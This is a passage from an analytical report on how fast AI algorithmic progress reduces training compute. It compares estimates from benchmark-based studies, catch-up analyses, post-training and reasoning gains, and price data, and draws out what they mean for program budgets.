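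In this model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of METR's time horizon. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, reported by The Information in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the returns to compute also diminish, as some of their data may indicate, even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

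These forecasts depend on the model's assumption that research compute drives algorithmic progress. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, so there is no past slowdown in compute growth from which to learn how algorithmic progress would respond. Part of the model has been tested on the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. Horizons rose with training compute in nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, and the slopes were similar. But those comparisons hold the algorithms fixed, so they do not test the assumption about research compute.

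The MIT results give a separate reason to expect some dependence. Inventions that help only in large runs can look unremarkable in small ones, and a laboratory that can afford only small experiments may discard them. Forethought adds that larger experiments make such inventions easier to spot, so compute can partly make up for poor judgement about which ideas to try. It argues that by 2026 even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at frontier scale.

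### Whether people and ideas can replace compute

The opposing view is that compute is just one input to research, and that good researchers can find better algorithms without using more and more chips. The speedup in matching GPT-2 is some evidence for this, because matching GPT-2 takes little compute. Researchers could also plausibly make progress this way by reading each other's work, choosing experiments more carefully and learning from small runs when the results carry over to large ones.

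Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tried adding researchers to their model, using an earlier estimate for OpenAI that gives labour about two thirds of the weight in research and compute one third. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because training compute still raises horizons directly, and because they assume OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6x a year.

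There is little direct evidence on how easily labour and compute can replace each other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that a 2025 study by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from changes in the relative prices of the two and reached no clear result. The essay suggests giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute, which would be informative but expensive. A cheaper option it suggests is asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

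A newer version of the argument is that AI systems will supply the labour. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using the company's Claude models, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers very likely too high. It calculates that AI progress could accelerate with compute and staff held fixed if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of test scores, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Even a fourfold gain would amount to only about 9% a point. That estimate describes the recent past and could rise, since the essay predicts that the effect will strengthen.

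AI labour also runs on chips, so a program with a fixed stock of them would have to take compute from its experiments or training runs to use it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. The program might still gain overall, but it would be moving compute from one use to another rather than replacing compute with labour in the ordinary sense.

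### The rate on a flat budget

The two versions of the research model give a rough idea of what a program on constant spending could expect from its own research. The table illustrates the equations and is not a forecast. It uses λ/β = 0.95, the value estimated for OpenAI, and the 1.49x yearly gain in hardware price-performance.

| Growth in research compute | Growth in research staff | Yearly rate if only compute matters | Yearly rate if labour matters too |
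|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 1.6x a year | 3.7x | 2.1x |
| 1.49x a year (constant spending) | 1.6x a year | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| 1.49x a year (constant spending) | none | 1.5x | 1.1x |

Giving labour more weight, as in the last row, helps a program short of chips only if the program keeps hiring or its researchers become more productive. A program with a truly flat budget can add neither staff nor much compute, so under the labour-heavy model its rate of algorithmic progress falls almost to nothing.

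Ho and colleagues measured algorithmic progress of 3x a year while leading developers were increasing their compute several times a year, so a program that holds spending flat cannot simply assume the same rate. At 1.5x a year instead of 3x, the estimated compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability in year ten is 1,024 times higher.

The best argument for a higher rate is that few public programs would depend on their own research alone. If the leading laboratories keep expanding and their methods become public, a program with constant spending can adopt those methods without paying for the experiments. It will still gain less than the laboratories do from methods that help mainly in runs larger than it can afford, and secrecy may delay its gains. A proposal that combines constant spending with an assumed 3x a year of algorithmic progress should state whose compute is expected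 to keep growing and how the resulting methods will reach the program.

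## Estimates from benchmark scores, from 6x to 60x a year

The 2024 study and the MIT experiments measure how well a model predicts text, and neither covers post-training or models released after 2023. Two studies from December 2025, the Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues and MIRI's post on catch-up progress, use newer models and compare their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics, programming and scientific reasoning. Benchmark scores reflect everything the developer did to a model, including post-training, and as expected, both studies find progress of more than 3x a year.

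### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two. At first nearly every model scores close to zero, and before long the best ones score close to 100%, so no single test gives a good record of progress over several years. Ho and colleagues got around this by estimating one ability number for every model and one difficulty number for every benchmark. They assumed that the two produce a score as follows:

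score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with ability near that difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI compares C to a chess player's Elo rating and D to the rating of a chess puzzle.

The data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each. To keep enough overlap, the team dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so the team set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of commonsense reasoning, to zero and its α to one. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 at its high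 reasoning setting has 2.65. Among models that set a new record, ability rose by an average of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

One number cannot fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, and Google's Gemini models do the reverse. Still, the scale is fairly stable. Ho and colleagues refitted it 100 times with a random part of the benchmarks removed, and the median yearly gain was 0.54 units. The large uncertainty comes from the next step, when they convert ability into compute.

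### Turning ability into compute

Ho and colleagues relate a model's ability to its training compute F with a second formula:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The constant k measures how much ability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the model's methods. At the central estimate of k, 0.168, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of ability.

The 2024 study had difficulty separating scale from better methods. To avoid this, the newer paper first estimates k from families of models that share the same methods and data and differ mainly in size. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, with four models each, had enough data. Their average k is 0.168. With k fixed, the team calculated b for every model with known training compute. Among models that set ability records, excluding distilled models, b rose by 0.297 units a year.

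If b rises by 0.297, then ln(F) can fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, without any loss of ability. The yearly factor is therefore:

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

This is the paper's figure of 6x a year, equal to a halving time of 4.7 months. It means that better methods account for slightly more than half of the 0.55 units that record-setting models gained each year. The remaining 0.25 units correspond to compute growth of about 4.5x a year, close to what other sources report for the largest runs.

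The result depends heavily on k, as the figures for the three families show. Each family's ranges are 95% intervals, while those in the last row span all three families.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain in b | Rate among ability records | Rate among the most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x (2x to 10x) | 8x (6x to 10x) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x (1x to 10x) | 4x (3x to 6x) |
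| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x (7x to 50x) | 30x (20x to 40x) |
| Average k | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6x (1x to 50x) | 9x (3x to 40x) |

A low k raises the estimated rate in two ways. Compute explains less of the past gain in ability, so methods must explain more and b rises faster. Each unit of b is also worth more compute, because matching it with compute alone would take a larger training run. The LLaMA 3.1 models have the lowest k and produce the whole top end of the range. Ho and colleagues do not know why k is so low for these models. Meta may have distilled the smaller ones from the largest, which would make them unusually good for their size, but the team knows of no evidence that it did. They trust this family less than the other two and kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it. Without it, the estimate would be 4x or 5x a year.

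The 1x to 50x range runs from the bottom of the lowest family's interval to the top of the highest family's, so it is not a 95% interval for the 6x figure. A planner who treats it as one gives a single puzzling family of four models a great deal of influence.

The last column of the table follows the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not they set an ability record. A laboratory can set a record with fairly ordinary methods by outspending everyone else, so the best methods may improve at a different rate from the methods behind the record-setting models. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best methods improve 9x a year.

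They also tried several other approaches, which gave estimates from 2.7x to 20x, so the 6x is uncertain. Putting the distilled models back, which also let them use Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, gave about 5x. Estimating k from all models at once, without separating families, gave 2.7x among ability records (95% interval 1.1x to 6.5x). That figure is probably too low, because newer models had both more compute and better methods, so the estimate attributes some of the gain from methods to compute. An ordinary regression of ability on compute and release date has the same difficulty separating the two causes, but it gave 20x (7x to 40x), more than seven times the 2.7x estimate.

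All of these versions assume that k stays the same from year to year, so that an improvement in methods is worth the same factor at 10^21 FLOP as at 10^25. But in the MIT experiments, the transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale. Ho and colleagues recognise the problem but had too few models at widely different scales to test for it. Their estimate of 6x a year applies to the scales at which leading developers worked between 2023 and 2025, and may not hold for much smaller or larger runs.

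### The least compute that reaches each score

MIRI's post measures ability with benchmark scores, without a formula. It takes the scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and combines them with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The index averaged ten benchmarks at the time. For each of several score levels (5, 10, 15 and so on), the post lists the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. A straight line fitted to those models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level.

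The table shows the nine levels in the post's main average. For the last column, the author removed one model at a time, worked out again which models belonged on the line, and refitted it.

| Score level | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute | Range when any one model is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16x | 9x to 22x |
| 10 | 3 | 70x | 1.2x to 10 million x |
| 15 | 6 | 11x | 8x to 13x |
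| 20 | 8 | 9x | 8x to 33x |
| 25 | 7 | 210x | 50x to 320x |
| 30 | 5 | 17x | 14x to 26x |
| 35 | 5 | 26x | 21x to 9,500x |
| 40 | 6 | 17x | 9x to 17,000x |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000x | 3,300x to 210,000x |

The author weighted the levels subjectively, giving less weight to the two lowest and none to levels 50 and above, which few models had yet reached. The weighted mean of the slopes is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57x, rounded to 60x in the post's title. The median is 16x, or a halving time of 2.9 months.

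The gap between the two averages comes mostly from one row. The line for a score of 45 covers less than seven months of 2025, during which the least compute needed to reach that score fell by a factor of roughly 330, which extrapolates to 30,000x over a full year. Without that row, the weighted mean is about 25x. Without the row for a score of 25 as well, it is 17x, almost the same as the median. For a planner, 16x summarizes this evidence better than 60x, which mainly reflects the steepness of one short line.

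As a check on the trend, the author compared two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23, or 11x less, and scored higher in its reasoning mode. At 57x a year, an 11x saving should take 7.1 months, which is close to the actual gap. But this is a single pair, chosen partly because both models were near the limit of compute efficiency when they were released. The two models were very close in ability before post-training, so reasoning does not explain the whole saving.

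The post does not use either average as a forecast. Its author forecasts 20x for the next year, also taking other research into account.

### What the critics and the author disagree about

Critics in the online discussion of the post first argued that two outliers drove the result, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, because their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When an inefficient model is the first to reach a score, the next model to reach it looks like a breakthrough. The author reran the analysis without either model, and the weighted mean fell from 57x to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. The critics accepted that their claim was wrong but noted that a fall to 44x is large for removing only two data points.

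The worry is reasonable, and the author gives a good example. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, but it is implausible that the field became ten times more efficient in a week. Ho and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly 5x less training compute. If efficiency improved 5x every month, it would improve 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year.

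The critics suggested splitting the estimate into one rate for catching up with models like Grok and Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini. This would help a budget office, because a program can save money by avoiding another developer's waste only once and should not expect the same saving every year.

The removal test supports the author's main point. At eight of the nine levels, the slope stays at 8x a year or more whichever single model is removed, so no one model accounts for the whole excess over 3x. But at the upper ends of the same ranges, removing one model can multiply the slope by hundreds, because each line has only a handful of models. This is why the critics called the method unreliable.

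Changing which compute estimates are included has a similar effect. With only the estimates that Epoch AI rates as confident, the slopes run from 1.2x to about 19,400x, with a weighted mean of 47x and a median of 13x. With every estimate included, the line for a score of 50, which the author gave no weight, starts at Grok 4 and falls by a factor of more than 10^16 a year. The author responds that the exact number is uncertain but nearly all of these results are above 3x, and the critics agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up progress.

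Two flaws in the data push the estimates up. The method always selects the model with the least compute, so models whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated tend to end up on the line, while overestimated ones usually don't. An early version of the analysis gave about 200x because of mistaken estimates for two small models. The data also lack weak models from before 2023. GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is the first model in the set to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, so the lines for the lower scores begin with a model far more capable than those scores require.

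A third flaw, the absence of many proprietary models, is harder to judge. OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of its early reasoning model o1, which would have reached Grok 3's level first and probably with less compute. Including o1 would flatten that line. But the critics thought the missing models generally make progress look slower than it was, since developers such as OpenAI are probably more efficient than those that publish their figures.

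#### Distilled models

Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because they wanted to relate ability to the compute of the final training run alone. The MIRI post calls this unprincipled for catch-up progress, since later developers will learn from earlier models unless someone stops them. Excluding distilled models is also difficult because laboratories often don't disclose whether they distilled a model. Both approaches are reasonable, since each suits a different question. Including distilled models changes the 2025 paper's estimate only slightly, from about 6x to about 5x a year.

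The post's stronger criticism of the 6x figure is that Ho and colleagues' preferred method takes k from only 12 models, all made by Meta. They put their direct estimates, which use much the same method as MIRI's, in an appendix on the grounds that they had too little data, yet those estimates rest on more models. The direct estimates range from 2x to 400x a year across ten bands of ability, with a median of 10x. MIRI's median is 16x, so the two medians are much closer together than the two headline figures.

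#### Tuning to the benchmarks

Developers can train a model to do well on popular tests, and test questions can leak into training data. Either would make newer models look better than they are and so raise the apparent rate of progress. The critics expected this to inflate MIRI's figures, and the author accepted it as an important limitation.

Ho and colleagues tested whether models do better on benchmarks for which leading laboratories publish their scores. Estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on these than on benchmarks for which none do, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap as large. The test is therefore inconclusive, but the possible effect is not negligible. At a k of 0.168, a gap of 0.12 units corresponds to about 2x in compute. If the whole gap had opened up over two years, the true rate would be about 4x a year instead of 6x.

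Another problem is that the Intelligence Index favours recent kinds of test. Several of its benchmarks require a model to use software tools over many steps, and hardly anyone trained for that in 2023. The author argues that people will want models that can do the work of their own time, so old tests are a poor guide to what a program will need. That is reasonable, but it means an estimate based on the index measures the cost of reaching abilities that people chose later, rather than abilities specified in advance, as in a fixed-ability target.

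#### The cost of running the model

Reasoning models get some of their ability by doing more computation each time someone uses them. The post scores these models at their highest reasoning effort but counts only their training compute, so part of the progress it reports is a shift in compute from training to use. In the Qwen comparison, the newer model produced about 60 million output tokens to complete the index, and the older one about 8.5 million. By the post's estimate, the run cost around $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older.

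The author thinks that running costs matter little for judging risk, because the absolute sums are small. One paper cited in the post found that a successful software exploit cost about $24 to produce with AI. The critics replied that running costs do matter for economically useful work. They are right about budgets, because a program that plans to use its model across a government will pay the running cost many millions of times, and the total could exceed what it saved on training compute.

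### A forecast that came due in September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The MIRI post predicted that a year later the least compute used to train any model scoring 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20x less, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, published his own forecast instead of betting. He predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 13x less, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. The two central figures were close, although Shah expected this measure to overstate true catch-up progress.

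The prediction has no clear outcome, and nobody seems to have published a verdict on it. Artificial Analysis replaced the version of the index used in the prediction weeks after the post appeared. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 3.0 ended in December 2025 and version 4.0 began in January 2026, with three benchmarks removed and three added. The new tests were harder. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below. The baseline model scored 32.9 in April, half its original score, according to Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp* (2026), a page that reproduces Artificial Analysis' scores.

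The company revised the index several more times before the deadline, reaching version 4.3 by September. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the leading model, Claude Opus 5, at 63. Taken literally, the prediction called for a cheap model to reach a score that the most expensive models had not reached eight weeks before the deadline. This is not evidence about algorithmic progress. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, warns generally that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

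A fairer check would measure how little compute it now takes to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp itself. Small models have certainly passed it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, scored 52, one point behind open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. That is far above 32.9, even allowing for the change of version between April and August.

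Training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the model's size. If all 27 billion parameters are used for every token, a budget of 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP would cover only about 1.2 trillion tokens of training data. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion. With that much data, Qwen 3.8 27B would have taken about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is only 1.3x less than the baseline and outside both forecasters' intervals. A smaller or sparser model might match the baseline with much less compute, since Qwen 3.8 27B is far better than it needs to be. The forecast of 20x could therefore have been right, but there isn't enough evidence to confirm it.

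The Epoch Capabilities Index grew out of the Rosetta Stone method and places old and new benchmarks on one scale. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scores 144 on it, according to Epoch AI's page on the model. The model ranked 10th of 142 when it came out and now ranks 100th of 242, so many models have passed it. Someone with good compute estimates for the smallest of those models could still work out the actual rate.

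If a program's goal is a score on an index that a company keeps revising, the target will change, and the program could reach the ability it originally had in mind but still miss the target. A program with a fixed-ability target should name the version of the tests, keep a copy of the questions and scoring rules, and set a limit on the cost of each model run.

### Which program each rate fits

The main estimates from the two studies measure several different things, and the differences matter when someone picks one for a budget.

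| Estimate | Central rate | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, records, k from all models | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x |
| Ho and colleagues, records, distilled models included | 5x | about 2x to 40x across families |
| Ho and colleagues, records, main result | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| Ho and colleagues, least compute in each ability band | 10x (median) | 2x to 400x |
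| MIRI, least compute at each score, median | 16x | 2x to 30,000x |
| MIRI, author's overall view for the next year | 20x | 2x to 200x |
| MIRI, least compute at each score, weighted mean | 57x | 9x to 30,000x |

A program that wants to reproduce an ability another developer has already shown can use the catch-up rates. A reasonable central range is 10x to 20x a year over the first year or two if the program can study or distil from strong open models, and lower if it can't. Suppose a program plans to match, in three years, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. It would need about 5 × 10^23 FLOP at 6x a year, 2 × 10^22 at 16x and 5 × 10^20 at 60x. The 60x estimate is 1,000 times smaller than the 6x estimate, and a program that budgeted for it would have almost no margin if the rate were lower.

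The 6x figure suits a program that hopes to be first to a new ability, because it comes from the models that set records. It is still generous, because it includes gains from reasoning models that raise running costs, and because the laboratories behind it were rapidly increasing their research compute. The lower figures of 2.7x and 5x are safer for a program whose spending will grow slowly, and the older pretraining figure of 3x falls between them.

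In the same study, Ho and colleagues estimate that a program with a fixed amount of compute would gain about 0.3 units of ability a year, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5, compared with 0.55 for the record-setting models. At 0.3, a program would take nearly two years to make a step as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which came out about half a year apart. Their direct comparisons of models with similar compute gave a median of 0.4 units a year, so 0.3 is not obviously too high, but those comparisons ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 and often used fewer than ten models.

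For a program that promises to keep up with the leading laboratories, the 9x figure for the most efficient models is the closest guide to how fast the best methods improve. Neither study measures how far the program's own rate would lag behind that of the laboratories.

All of these rates come from short records. MIRI's longest line covers 29 months, and every line for a score of 25 or more covers less than a year. The main analysis by Ho and colleagues starts in 2023. A planner can use these figures for the first two or three years of a program with some confidence that the true catch-up rate is above 3x a year, but applying 16x or 20x to the tenth year would be a guess.

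## Dividing the gain between pretraining, post-training and reasoning

The rates measured from benchmark scores combine gains from every stage of training, but a program pays for those stages separately. Post-training has usually taken far less compute than pretraining and can still greatly improve a model's abilities. Reasoning models also shift part of their cost from training to use, because they compute for longer for each request. A planner who applies a rate like 6x a year to a budget needs to know which costs it reduces.

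### Why the rates multiply

Epoch AI describes an algorithmic improvement as a shift in the curve that relates ability to training compute. After the shift, a developer needs less compute, by some factor, to reach the same ability. Two shifts in a row multiply. Suppose a model needs 600 units of pretraining compute. Better pretraining methods cut that to 200, and better post-training then makes a 100-unit model as good as a 200-unit one. The total saving is 3 × 2 = 6x, or in general:

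g(total) = g(pretraining) × g(post-training)

The 6x saving assumes that post-training helps the newer base model as much as it helped the older one and costs almost nothing. If post-training in the example cost 100 units for each model, the total cost would fall from 700 to 200, a saving of 3.5x.

Dividing the 6x benchmark figure by the 3x pretraining figure leaves 2x a year for post-training. This estimate is rough because the 3x is based on how well models released from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, while the 6x is based on how later models scored on tests of skill. Any error in either figure also changes the result. Post-training would get 2.9x with the 2.1x that the MIT experiments imply for pretraining, and 1.5x if pretraining had sped up to 4x. The 6x also includes any gains from models thinking longer when used, which saves no training compute.

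### Compute-equivalent gains

A direct estimate needs a way to compare post-training methods with extra pretraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more pretraining compute a model would need to improve as much as it does with the method.

In one example, researchers at OpenAI trained a second model, called a verifier, to judge whether proposed solutions to school-level mathematics problems were correct. A model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. It beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had no verifier and had taken about 26x as much compute to pretrain. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore more than 26x. Training the verifier took only about 0.05% of the pretraining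 compute, but running the system took about 200x as much compute per problem.

The same measure works for changes to pretraining, as in the MIT experiments, and Epoch AI has applied it to a small version of GPT-2. A planner can multiply the two kinds of gain because they share this unit.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and ran no experiments. Some of their estimates appear below.

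| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | over 20x on some tests | 0.1% | 1x |
| Prompting the model to think step by step | over 9x on many tests | none | 10x |
| An agent program that searches over possible actions | over 10x on a programming test | none | about 80x |
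| A verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26x on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200x |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | about 10x on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1x |

Most of the surveyed methods gave a gain of more than 5x. These numbers are dated, since all of the methods predate reasoning models, but they explain why people began to treat post-training as a separate source of progress.

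Multiplying the rows together would be a mistake, as it would be with the inventions in the MIT experiments. Davidson and colleagues suspected that methods aimed at the same task have diminishing returns, though few studies had tested methods both separately and together. A huge gain can also mean that extra pretraining does little for a given test. For one mathematics benchmark, their straight-line scaling formula gave a gain of 1.2 million from fine-tuning and majority voting (submitting the model's most common answer). They warned that some of these estimates seemed implausibly high.

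### The gain from reasoning models

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's likely base model, would have needed to match o1's benchmark scores. They used an S-shaped curve fitted to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much.

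Repeating the calculation for other tests and models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its reasoning successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave estimates from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train than the models they came from.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could compare the two modes. They attributed roughly half of the gain to the extra training and half to the longer thinking. Because the gains multiply, each half of a 10x gain is about 3.2x. A program that counts the full 10x as a reduction in training compute is therefore committing to long answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many output tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied that number by another 10 to 20.

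The estimate is fragile because it depends on guesses about which base model each reasoning model was built on, and few models had published enough data to fit a curve. Ho and Berg also ignored improvements in pretraining between the models, which they thought might make the reasoning gain look too small. The gain also varies by task. About 10% of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning did little for creative writing or for guessing where a photograph was taken. They suspect that reasoning helps most where a computer can easily check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. A government program that wants an AI system to draft policy or manage projects should probably expect a gain of less than 10x.

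### A single jump and a yearly rate

A 10x gain that happens once is very different from a gain of 10x every year. To turn a single gain G into an average yearly factor over n years, take its nth root:

yearly factor = G^(1/n)

A one-time 10x gain equals 1.58x a year when averaged over five years, or 1.26x a year over ten. If pretraining methods also improve 3x a year, the combined five-year average is about 4.7x a year. A planner who mistook the one-time gain for a yearly one would use 30x a year and underestimate the compute needed in year five by a factor of 10,000.

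Even 1.58x is too high for many programs, because it applies only if the starting cost describes a model from before the jump. If a program takes a 2026 reasoning model as its baseline, that baseline already includes the 10x gain, so the factor for that jump should be 1.

The jump is also hard to reconcile with the 2x residual. The data behind the 6x figure cover roughly 2023 to 2025, and a 10x gain over two years is 3.2x a year, which would leave only about 1.9x a year for pretraining. Either the reasoning gain averaged much less than 10x across the 38 benchmarks, which is likely because Ho and Berg used tests that suit reasoning, or pretraining improved more slowly than 3x a year. Probably both are partly true.

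It is harder to tell whether post-training gains will continue. Davidson and colleagues thought some methods, such as majority voting, might be "one time gains" because there are only so many ways to choose among answers. They thought better tools, fine-tuning data and agent programs could keep improving. Ho and Berg expected high returns to reasoning for at least another year, partly because the approach was new.

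The evidence mostly suggests that the speedup around the arrival of reasoning models was more than a one-time jump. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, a change that roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. After a single jump, progress should have returned to the old pace, but an Epoch AI update in September 2026 put the pace since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The index also rises when developers spend more on compute, so it can't show that algorithms alone kept up the faster pace.

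### What reinforcement learning costs

Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. At first this took little compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that before reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, and that the new methods let them cut pretraining compute to about a tenth without losing performance.

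Epoch AI illustrates the gain with round numbers. A model like GPT-4.5 might cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With reasoning methods, $2 million of post-training on a $20 million base model could match its performance. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about 9. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI built GPT-5 roughly this way, and that it very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025. OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a larger base model, but that would have needed more time, experiments and post-training data than it had while rivals were catching up.

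The saving depended on post-training using very little compute. Tripling post-training adds only 2% to total compute when it starts at 1% of pretraining, but doubles the total when it starts equal to pretraining. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow 10x every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. For this reason, Epoch AI said in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than a year and that OpenAI's next flagship model would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, makes a similar argument about METR's measurements. It reports that time horizons were growing about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024, and predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending.

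A program that starts now should therefore not budget post-training at 1% of pretraining. Developers have published little about what they spend on reinforcement learning, so any figure is a guess, but budgeting as much for post-training as for pretraining seems a safer starting point.

Although GPT-5's final training run was cheaper, OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute rose. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that it went from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, the year GPT-5 was released.

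As with distillation, the stated cost of a small model trained on synthetic data may leave out the cost of training the large model that generated its data. Programs that use synthetic data should state whether they include that cost, because including it can change the total by far more than a year of algorithmic progress would.

### From training to use

A program can spread the cost of training over every later use of the model, but it pays for a long answer each time. Epoch AI (2026) explains that reinforcement learning opens up harder tasks largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well, and that harder tasks often need more steps anyway. It was responding to the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks that reinforcement learning is approaching its limits and that most further gains will have to come from spending more each time a model runs. Epoch AI is less worried because the cost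 of any fixed ability falls fast once a model has reached it.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes that rising AI bills will make automation unaffordable. It argues that models cost more per task because they now complete longer tasks, and that at the task length where they succeed half the time, they still cost roughly 3% of what a person would. If so, a program that uses AI in place of staff can afford much longer answers, though at that task length it would also have to pay someone to identify the failed attempts.

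Total spending can rise even as prices fall. The price per token has fallen more than 90% since 2023, but spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, according to an index quoted by Fortune (2026). An agency that budgets for this year's use at next year's prices may set aside too little, because its staff may use the system far more once it works well.

### What prices show

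Falling prices are another way to estimate algorithmic progress, because most developers publish their prices but not how much compute they use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined archived token prices with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the cost of a full run. This is fairer to older models than comparing prices per token, since reasoning models use many more tokens.

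Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, the price of a given score fell 5.3x a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7x a year on a test of competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, it fell 4.7x a year, but with only 13 data points the 90% interval ran from 0.7x to 32x, a range that includes rising prices.

Part of this fall comes from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which sell for close to cost because any company can run them. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, leaving about 3.2x a year on the science test (90% interval 1.5x to 6.8x) and 3.3x on the mathematics test (1.4x to 7.9x). They attribute this remainder to better algorithms.

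The result holds only for the best-value models. When every open model is included, progress is 1.9x a year on the mathematics test and unclear on the science test, at 0.85x a year (0.4x to 1.7x). The hardware adjustment is also slightly too large. It assumes that chip costs fall 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, but the Epoch AI page cited for it reports that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the algorithmic remainder to about 3.5x.

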